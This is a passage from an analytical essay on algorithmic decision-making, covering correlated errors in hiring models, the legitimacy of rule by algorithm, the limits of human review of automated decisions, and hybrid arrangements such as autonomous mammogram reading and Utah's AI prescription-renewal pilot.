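One cause was that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at several employers for most of a year. The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models, so none would have been rejected by all of them. But people apply for only some jobs, and to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, an applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

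The study doesn't measure how good the applicants were, so some of the people every model rejected may have been unsuitable. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with those from 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large companies, where rejections looked independent. This contrast is less telling than it seems, because the fictitious applications were written to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ways that any sensible employer would notice.

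Using language models from different companies may not restore much variety, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent.

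The same study found some benefits. When each firm had one job to fill, hired applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model, because they had more offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending 30 applications instead of one, which helps people who have little time to apply. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. In that simulation, greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

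Newer models still fail together, but not in every case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions and found that all 15 gave wrong answers to the same 3 per cent or so of questions in each set. The average correlation between pairs of models predicted only 0.1 per cent for one set and 0.5 per cent for the other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 other tasks, while a group of other models had a correlation of 0.90. An employer therefore can't tell from a general benchmark whether using two hiring models gives applicants a real second chance.

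Some of the agreement between models is desirable. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten openly available models to choose between pairs of invented applicants. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models turned down rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what employers want. But eight of the ten also shifted against older applicants. After post-training, that share was 20.1 per cent among applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5 per cent among those aged 22 to 35. An older applicant can look for a fairer company when prejudice varies between companies, but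 this is much harder if the companies' models share the prejudice.

### The threat of algocracy

People whose claims a government rejects can't turn to a competitor, so the objection to a single public system has to be different. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that relying on algorithms can make public decisions less legitimate, meaning that the government has a weaker moral claim to make and enforce them. He draws on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, which is that even if experts do know best, it doesn't follow that everyone else has to accept them as rulers. Algocracy, or rule by algorithm, raises the same problem, because a system might decide well even if citizens can't understand its decisions or take part in them. Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or accommodating them would work without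 sacrificing other things people value about collective decisions.

Bureaucracies have always standardised decisions, often with good reason, since two claimants with the same needs should get the same benefit. Few citizens understand the tax code or helped to write it, but lawyers, journalists and opposition politicians can read it, attack a particular clause in public and campaign to repeal it. Most citizens take part through people like these. If an agency uses a model that has learned a meaning of "unable to work" from old case files, there may be no clause to attack. But a published points formula may be easier to debate than the unwritten habits of a thousand officials. This objection to algorithms therefore applies only to opaque ones.

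*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity isn't objectionable in itself, and makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. This explains why people don't mind that the software controlling traffic lights is opaque. But if the public has a right to a say in the rules that govern it, this view is closer to Danaher's than it appears. An agency that can't state its rule would violate that right even if every claimant received the correct amount.

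Private power needs a different justification, because nobody elects an employer. People usually accept that a firm may choose its staff by its own standards, partly because those it rejects can go elsewhere. This justification weakens as more firms adopt the same standards. Ten employers who buy the same software can reject much the same people, as they would if they had agreed on a blacklist, and none of them may know it. The vendor then has more influence over who works in an industry than any single employer had, though it answers mainly to its customers. Giving individuals a right to a human decision would do little to limit this influence, as Huq argues about concentrated power generally.

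### Is one system easier to correct?

Defenders of a single system can answer both the economic and the political objections by arguing that one system is easier to correct than thousands of officials. Hedden and Raghavan make this argument about discrimination, which should be easier to find when every outcome depends on one ranking. Correcting that ranking would help everyone at once, while retraining thousands of recruiters would be slow and might not work.

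A single system gets corrected only if somebody wants to correct it. The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt's income averaging at any time, but the scheme ran for about four years. A single vendor may also have more than one system. Across all positions combined, pymetrics's recommendations passed the usual American test for racial disparity, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. When Bommasani and colleagues checked positions separately, 10.6 per cent failed the test for Black applicants.

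A mistake is also harder to notice when everyone makes it. Researchers found the problem with American asylum decisions because judges in the same building disagreed sharply. If every judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombians, the figures would have looked consistent, and nobody could have told from them that the standard was unusually strict.

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that a system gathers no evidence about the people it passes over if it always picks whoever looks best so far. They simulated a choice between two options of unknown quality, in which each decision-maker picked the one with the better record. If the better option had an unlucky start, decision-makers who shared all their information could abandon it for good. Separate groups that didn't share information with each other were together more likely to produce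 enough evidence to identify the better option, because an unlucky start in one group didn't affect the others. In hiring, the abandoned option might be applicants without degrees. An industry that relies on one system could reduce this risk by regularly hiring a few people the system ranks low, but each firm would rather its competitors bear that expense.

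## Does human review make an algorithm's decisions accountable?

An institution can have a person check each of its software's decisions before it takes effect. It may expect this reviewer to catch errors, weigh unusual facts, bear responsibility for the result, and reassure the person affected that somebody has looked at their case. A reviewer can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. For instance, a clerk who signs whatever the software proposes gives a refused claimant somebody to blame but doesn't correct any errors.

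Many governments rely on human reviewers to make algorithms acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court cases from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can do what these policies ask.

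### Can people tell when the software is wrong?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an algorithm's output despite other available evidence that should have led them to reject it. They may act on a bad recommendation, or fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Green describes police in London who judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and it persists even when people are explicitly told to check.

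People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice from the software. A reviewer therefore has to judge which of its recommendations to distrust.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing the performance of people, AI and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. On average, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

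Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which combining people with an AI was less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

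Suppose people overrode the AI on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews, and this lowered the number of correct judgments from 73 to 69. They must have corrected 8 errors and introduced 12. An employer with similar results could truthfully say that its human reviewers caught 8 errors in every 100 cases, even though it would have made fewer errors without them.

Institutions often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Green points out that judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. But staff who predict worse than the software on average may still be able to spot particular kinds of error. Green cites a study in which child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes.

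In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both, and sometimes with neither. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain.

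These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so automation bias wasn't their main problem. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a disease affects one patient in ten, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at about 31 per cent. If the AI then flags the patient because of the same shadow, her estimate shouldn't change. But if she counts the flag as separate evidence of equal strength, she will raise her estimate to 64 per cent. A hospital that records "AI and radiologist agree" may also be counting one observation twice.

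More recent AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 standard deviations. This analysis and the earlier one cover different experiments and their margins of error overlap, so they don't show that combinations are getting worse. Peer-reviewed experiments also lag behind the newest models. But if adding a person hurts accuracy most when the AI is the better of the two, stronger models will make it harder for a reviewer to improve accuracy.

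Explanations may not solve the problem. In the 2024 analysis, they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people who received explanations gained more from AI than people who didn't, but perhaps only because they followed good advice more often. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

### Do reviewers notice unusual facts?

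A reviewer may have information the software lacks, like the colleague in Meehl's example who has seen the professor's hip cast. Courts are a good test of this because judges meet defendants and hear arguments that no risk score includes.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone without a deposit or to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial that randomised whether the official saw a recommendation based on the person's age and criminal history. The paper's 2024 version reports 1,891 cases. The official's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the official hadn't seen it and about 25 per cent when the official had. Seeing it did not significantly improve the decisions, and the official did not reliably override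 it in the right cases.

However, following the algorithm automatically would have been worse, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the official with a large language model would also have made the decisions less accurate. So the official protected some defendants from a harsh algorithm. This isn't good evidence that the official noticed unusual facts, since being more lenient with everyone would also have reduced unnecessary bail.

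In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found new criminal activity in 28 per cent of cases where the recommendation was available and 27 per cent where it wasn't, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either. The researchers suspect the score was poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones. They also estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If so, even an excellent reviewer with excellent advice could have achieved little.

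Judges may also depart from an algorithm's recommendations because they have other goals. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing. The scores changed judges' sentences, but judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other goals. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. A judge who thinks young people are less to blame might be lenient with a 19-year-old whom the score marks as likely to reoffend. Green cites evidence of a less defensible pattern, in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

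*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The evidence from courts therefore gives little support to the hope that people will make better decisions by combining a score with their own knowledge. In the radiology experiment, however, radiologists' diagnoses did improve when they were given the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. People can use extra facts when they have them, but a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs and its answer has no such advantage.

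### Losing the skill to review

If Kuflik is right that people who rely heavily on a program lose touch with the work, reviewers may gradually lose the ability to spot its mistakes. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that may become cancerous, and software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using such software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones.

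Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspected that overreliance on AI partly caused the fall, according to Fortune (2025). But the study was observational and nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software, so a change in the patients, the season or something else at the centres might explain the fall.

A later trial in Norway didn't find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent after giving it up, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but their detection rate afterwards was not significantly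 different from their initial rate. Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures among doctors who had trained with it, though they studied only six doctors.

It is therefore too early to say that using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. If it does, the loss would be hard to see. Suppose software misses 10 of every 100 growths and an alert doctor finds 7 of those 10, so together they find 97. If the doctor's skill declines and she finds only 4, together they still find 94. The hospital's overall detection rate would barely change, even though she would be catching over 40% fewer of the growths the software missed. The hospital might notice her decline only when the software failed badly and she had to work without it.

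### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber had put an employee at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes while the employee had nothing to do but watch. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her, because nobody had programmed it to recognise people crossing the road outside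 a crossing. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The employee was held criminally liable, and Uber was not.

The employee was looking down and had allegedly been watching a phone, so they may well have deserved some blame. But Uber relied on a person to stay alert through long stretches of doing nothing, which people are bad at, and warned them too late to act. If only the employee is held responsible for the death, nobody has to explain those choices.

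Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers for misusing it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but their bosses had given them this tool and presumably expected them to use it.

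A manager can avoid blame for a decision by attributing it to an algorithm (agency laundering) or to a junior colleague whom the institution has assigned to work with the algorithm (a moral crumple zone). Human review makes it easier to blame the colleague, because the reviewer's name is on the decision.

### How much control did the reviewer have?

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement by how much a person can affect what the system does. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the process continue or stop it. In *endpoint action*, the software finishes its work, then the person makes one real choice that settles the outcome. In *involved interaction*, the person and the software pass the task back and forth, and the person's answers shape what the software does next. The table applies these categories to a benefits office and suggests what an officer could fairly answer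 for in each.

| Arrangement | What the officer can do | What she could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let a refusal go out, or stop it | Ignoring an obvious fault that she had time to notice |
| Endpoint action | Read the software's assessment, then grant or refuse the claim | Her choice, if she had enough information to make it herself |
| Involved interaction | Settle disputed facts and judgements while the software works through the claim | The answers she gave, but not a hidden fault in how the software used them |

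Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because the software's questions reveal something about how it is reaching its answer. But they also think that the more often a person and a machine exchange work, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. If the person only makes a single choice at the end, her role is much clearer, but she may know very little about how the software reached its result. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

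The trade-off is less severe than this suggests. Under endpoint action, it is easy to identify who made the final choice, but she may not have had enough control to deserve the blame. For example, an officer should not be blamed for approving a refusal because the software misread a medical report she never received. An office can also make involved interaction easier to trace by keeping the officer's answers and a copy of the software. It can then rerun the claim with one answer changed and see whether the outcome changes. This won't always work, since a different answer may lead to different later questions, but it would often show more about the officer's influence than a signature does.

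An arrangement can also change from one category to another without anyone redesigning it. If the officer can grant or refuse every claim but has only a minute for each and accepts the software's proposal 99.9 per cent of the time, she may only be monitoring. Her rate of agreement doesn't prove this, because the software might be right that often. To find out, her managers would have to see what she does when it is wrong.

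### Green's case against relying on oversight

People often regard algorithms' decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, so it may comfort a claimant to hear that an officer has reviewed her case. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks people want a human involved because they want decisions they can understand and argue about. A reviewer who never meets the claimant and only ticks a box doesn't give her such a decision. The review may even leave the claimant worse off if she decides not to appeal because she believes somebody has already considered her side.

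Green thinks human oversight gives the public a similar false comfort. Many policies let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees them, but the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do this. He argues that requiring oversight therefore doesn't remove the dangers that led lawmakers to require it. It does make the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt tools that the public would otherwise reject. When one of these tools does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who should have stopped it instead of the people who chose it.

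Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is pointless unless it changes some sentences, and changing them raises all the worries about error and due process that discretion was meant to settle. He also describes an Austrian employment agency that praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

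Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that officials constantly need to override. He adds that even perfect reviewers couldn't fix a system that is unjust when it works well. For example, accurate facial recognition might make oppressive surveillance more effective.

The argument shows that human review isn't enough to justify using an algorithm, but not that reviewers are useless. The official in Dane County did better than the algorithm would have alone, and the child-welfare workers corrected many errors. Green accepts that simply removing human oversight would be the wrong response.

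### Institutional oversight and its limits

Green would instead make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show that using the algorithm doesn't cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. It would then have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion. If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would need experimental evidence that they could do so. Researchers might test the arrangement on members of the public, then on the officials who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring it after adoption.

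The agency would have to publish this justification and get it approved by the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires council approval for surveillance technology, following a public meeting. The police chief who bought a bad facial recognition system would then have to defend the purchase before anyone was arrested, and would find it harder to blame a detective afterwards.

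One objection is that the proposal puts the burden of proof on only one side. Green would normally keep decisions with people until an agency has shown that an algorithm helps. But the asylum judges in Miami never had to show that they were consistent, and applicants would suffer if a long approval process delayed a better system. Agencies could meet this objection by publishing the same kind of evidence about their existing human decisions.

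Public approval may also create the false comfort that Green criticises. Councillors may not understand the evidence, and a majority may approve a system whose mistakes fall on a minority. The agency can then say that the public agreed. Green admits that nobody has yet worked out how to secure robust public participation, though a public vote at least shows who made the choice.

The proposal is also better at preventing bad systems than at correcting individual decisions. A council can approve an excellent housing check that still confuses Catherine Taylor with someone else. She then needs a person who can look at her evidence and change the result. Institutional oversight can't replace that individual review, but it can make sure reviewers have what they need to do it.

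### What a reviewer needs

*Time* is the easiest condition to check. An officer who must review 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including opening the file. Clyde argues that an institution with enough staff to review every decision properly wouldn't need the software. This is too strong, because checking one disputed fact can be much quicker than processing a whole claim. But it is a good reason to doubt any institution that claims both large staff savings and careful review of every case. Such an institution might do better to review fewer cases thoroughly, such as a random sample and those that people contest.

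The reviewer also needs independent information. She might read the claimant's letter, telephone him, or look at the original scan without the software's marks on it. Green cites evidence that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. This takes longer, but it gives the reviewer an answer to compare with the software's, and a record of her preliminary decisions shows whether she still forms her own opinions. She also needs to know what the software has already taken into account, so that she doesn't count the same fact twice.

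*Authority to overrule* has to exist in practice as well as in her job description. If she must write a page of reasons and get a supervisor's approval to disagree with the software, but can agree with one click, she will have a strong incentive to agree. Asking for brief reasons for a random sample of agreements too would make the two choices more equal. Sterz and colleagues, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, add that an effective overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, and share the aims of the oversight. An officer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may have little reason to overrule the software, even with full authority to do so.

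Without feedback, neither the reviewer nor her managers can know whether she is helping. She could correct most of the errors that reach her and still cause more mistakes than she fixes by overturning correct decisions. Her managers could measure her performance by mixing in old cases whose correct answers are now known, including some that the software got wrong. If she misses most of those errors, they should find out whether she lacks skill, information or time before they hold her responsible. If they gave her only 72 seconds a case, they should be held responsible for the result.

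## When is it justified to divide a decision between human and algorithm?

A hybrid arrangement is any division of one decision, or of a stream of decisions, between humans and algorithms. Having a person check every output is only one example. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so an institution should not assume that a hybrid is a safe compromise. It needs a reason for dividing the work the way it does, and somebody has to answer for the errors that the division causes.

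### Four ways to divide the work

In one arrangement, people *set the criteria* and an algorithm applies them. Dawes's research supports this, since he found that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. The arrangement also leaves value choices to people. For example, a council that allocates school places can debate how to weigh distance against siblings, then have software apply the result to 5,000 children. The councillors can answer for the rule, but nobody has considered whether it suits a particular child. If the software measures distance in a straight line, a girl who lives across a river from a school may get a place there even though the nearest bridge is four miles away. The arrangement works best when people can foresee most cases and an official has the authority to correct the rest.

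An algorithm can also *settle the clear cases* and pass the others to people. This makes sense if the algorithm is usually right when it is confident. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists benefited from the AI's predictions only when it was confident.

It also matters which answers the software may give alone. A benefits office could let software grant clear claims and send all the others to an official, so that no claim is refused unless a person has considered it. But when an employer lets software reject the applicants it rates weakest, nobody at the firm has considered them, and because they never start work, nobody finds out which rejections were mistakes.

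Having a person and an algorithm judge independently is worth the expense if mistakes are serious and the two tend to make different ones. Suppose a doctor and a program each have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the hospital recalls every patient whom either of them flags, it catches 99 per cent of the ill patients and correctly clears about 90 per cent of the healthy ones. If it recalls only patients whom both flag, it catches 81 per cent and clears 99.75 per cent. The rule for disagreements therefore affects many patients, and whoever chose it should be accountable along with the doctor. Independent judgement is harder to justify in hiring, where a recruiter and a program may disagree because they use different criteria.

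Finally, the algorithm can decide and a *human can hear appeals*. This suits decisions where the people affected can tell that something is wrong and the institution can correct it in time. For example, a woman who loses her benefits knows what she earned, so she can tell if the decision was wrong. Appeals don't protect a woman whose cancer the software missed, because her result was reassuring and gave her no reason to appeal.

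Appeals also do nothing for people who don't make them. During Robodebt, a tribunal member ruled that income averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the government kept sending demands to other people. An office can help some of these people by treating successful appeals as evidence about similar cases. If 30 out of 40 appeals involving handwritten payslips succeed, it should reopen every refusal that involved one.

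### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Vara's new product decides clear cases on its own. About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, according to Vara, yet European programmes have two radiologists read each one. As The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains, the CE mark covers only organised screening, so the software may not clear a woman who has come to a clinic because she found a lump. This limit is sensible, because cancer is much more common among women with symptoms, so a "normal" result would be wrong more often. The CE mark doesn't oblige programmes to use the feature, and national guidelines will determine whether they can.

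Vara bases its case partly on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when they used it. But The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support. If the software wrongly classed a scan as normal, a radiologist could still spot the tumour. PRAIM is good evidence that software can help radiologists find cancers, but it doesn't show what happens when they stop looking at some of the scans.

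PRAIM's two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Randomly assigning women to one arrangement or the other would solve this problem. Researchers would then need to follow the women until their next screening and count the *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a normal result and before the next mammogram. This count is a better test of autonomous reading than the number of cancers found at screening, which can rise because a programme detects small cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Most interval cancers, by contrast, cause symptoms soon after the woman is told that her scan was normal.

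*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study that assessed a similar arrangement using old scans from 30,724 examinations in Norway's national programme. The study estimated that if an AI had chosen which scans needed a radiologist, radiologists' reading would have fallen by about 70 per cent and the programme would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers it found. The scans were three-dimensional, so the figures may not apply to ordinary mammograms.

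Vara argues that good study results aren't enough, because software can perform differently with new equipment or different patients. Its monitoring system, ATMON, therefore sets each site's operating point, which determines how readily the software calls a scan normal. If a site's equipment or results change too much, ATMON returns the site to full human reading.

Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to experienced pilots. The comparison holds only if there are still enough radiologists to take over. Suppose a site screens 100,000 women a year and the software clears 60,000 of them. Radiologists reading the other 40,000 scans twice would do 80,000 readings a year. Returning to full double reading would require a rate of 200,000 a year, two and a half times as many. A site that has cut its staff to match the lower number can't safely switch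 back, so it should keep some radiologists in reserve or have an agreement to borrow them.

### Four missed cancers

Suppose, as an invented example, that the software at the same site clears the scans of 60,000 women without a radiologist reading them, and 12 of these women have cancer. Radiologists would have missed eight of these cancers anyway, so autonomous reading would spare them 60,000 women's scans but miss four cancers they would have caught.

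| | Radiologists read everything twice | Software clears 60,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Cancers missed among the 60,000 | 8 | 12 |

The programme saves 120,000 readings, and four more women get a late diagnosis. That is one woman for every 30,000 readings saved.

Whether this is justified depends on what the programme does with the time it saves. Suppose radiologists are in short supply, and the programme uses 40,000 of the saved readings to screen another 20,000 women and finds 100 cancers. Leaving those cancers undetected to find the other four would be hard to defend. The programme could instead have a third radiologist read each of the 40,000 scans the software did not clear. If that uncovered ten more cancers, the programme would miss six fewer overall. But if the health service simply employs fewer radiologists, it has accepted four late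 diagnoses to save money, and would have to show that the money does more good elsewhere.

The programme should also consider less drastic changes. Suppose one radiologist reading the 60,000 scans would catch three of the four cancers. Moving from two radiologists to one would then save 60,000 readings and miss one more cancer, while moving from one to none would save another 60,000 and miss three more. The first step might be worthwhile even if the second is not, but the programme would not see this if it compared only double reading with no reading.

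The real figures could be worse than the invented ones. If double reading finds 600 cancers among the 100,000 women and the software misses 2.7 per cent of them, as in the Norwegian study, the software would delay 16 women's diagnoses rather than four. A third reading that found ten cancers would no longer make up for those delays. But the software would also spare some healthy women among the 60,000 an unnecessary recall and a frightening wait.

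Monitoring protects women much better against a breakdown of the software than against a gradual decline, which it might not reveal. Suppose the number of cancers that the software misses but radiologists would have caught rises from four to 20. The site would find 580 cancers in a year instead of 596. A number of this size typically varies by about 24 in either direction by chance, so nobody could tell from the detection rate that anything was wrong. Having two radiologists check a random tenth of the cleared scans would take 12,000 readings and find only about two of the 20. If a new scanner made the software miss 200 cancers, either the detection rate or the rechecked scans would reveal the problem.

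The four women would want to know why nobody saw their tumours. At first, nobody can tell which four of the 12 they are. As the cancers are diagnosed, the programme could mix the old scans with others and ask radiologists to read them all without telling them which women fell ill. It should do this for all 12, since each has reason to wonder whether a doctor would have seen her tumour.

The programme owes these women the main explanation, because it turned the feature on and accepted that some cancers would go unnoticed. It should be able to tell them how many cancers it expected to miss, how it used the radiologists' time it freed, and why it thought that benefit justified the missed cancers. The vendor should have to show that it concealed no known weakness and that the software performed as promised. A site that changed its scanner without checking the effect has to answer for that. The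 radiologists have nothing to explain, because they never received the scans.

If the exchange was justified and everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame. The four women still have a good claim to compensation, because they were harmed by a policy that benefited others. If the second reading doesn't identify them, the programme could pay each of the 12 women a third of the full amount. It should also tell women before their scan that software may be the only reader, and whom they can ask about a mistake. Otherwise, a woman may assume that a doctor has checked her mammogram and ignore a lump she finds a few months later.

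### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a different division of work for treatment. When a prescription runs out, somebody has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed and whether the same drug is still suitable. Since January 2026, the state has allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to make this judgment. State and federal law don't technically permit it, but Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

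The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label on their medicine, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The software checks the answers against clinical guidelines and a database of prescriptions. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, but it can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

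The agreement planned to reduce the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Handing over authority in phases is reasonable because each phase can produce evidence about whether the next would be safe. But 250 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. If 1.2 per cent of renewals were dangerous, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 250. And with 190 drugs on the list, 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug, so a problem with a particular drug might easily go unnoticed.

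The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since improved the test. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

### What the agreement figures measure

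In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the remaining cases they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the file. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. When the software referred a patient to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctors agreed 69 per cent of the time and thought it too cautious the rest of the time.

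The software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would agree with about 655 of these and question 65, and a second doctor would approve about 43 of the 65. The second review could only raise the rate of agreement, because nobody reviewed the 655 that the first doctor had approved. A second doctor might have questioned some of those.

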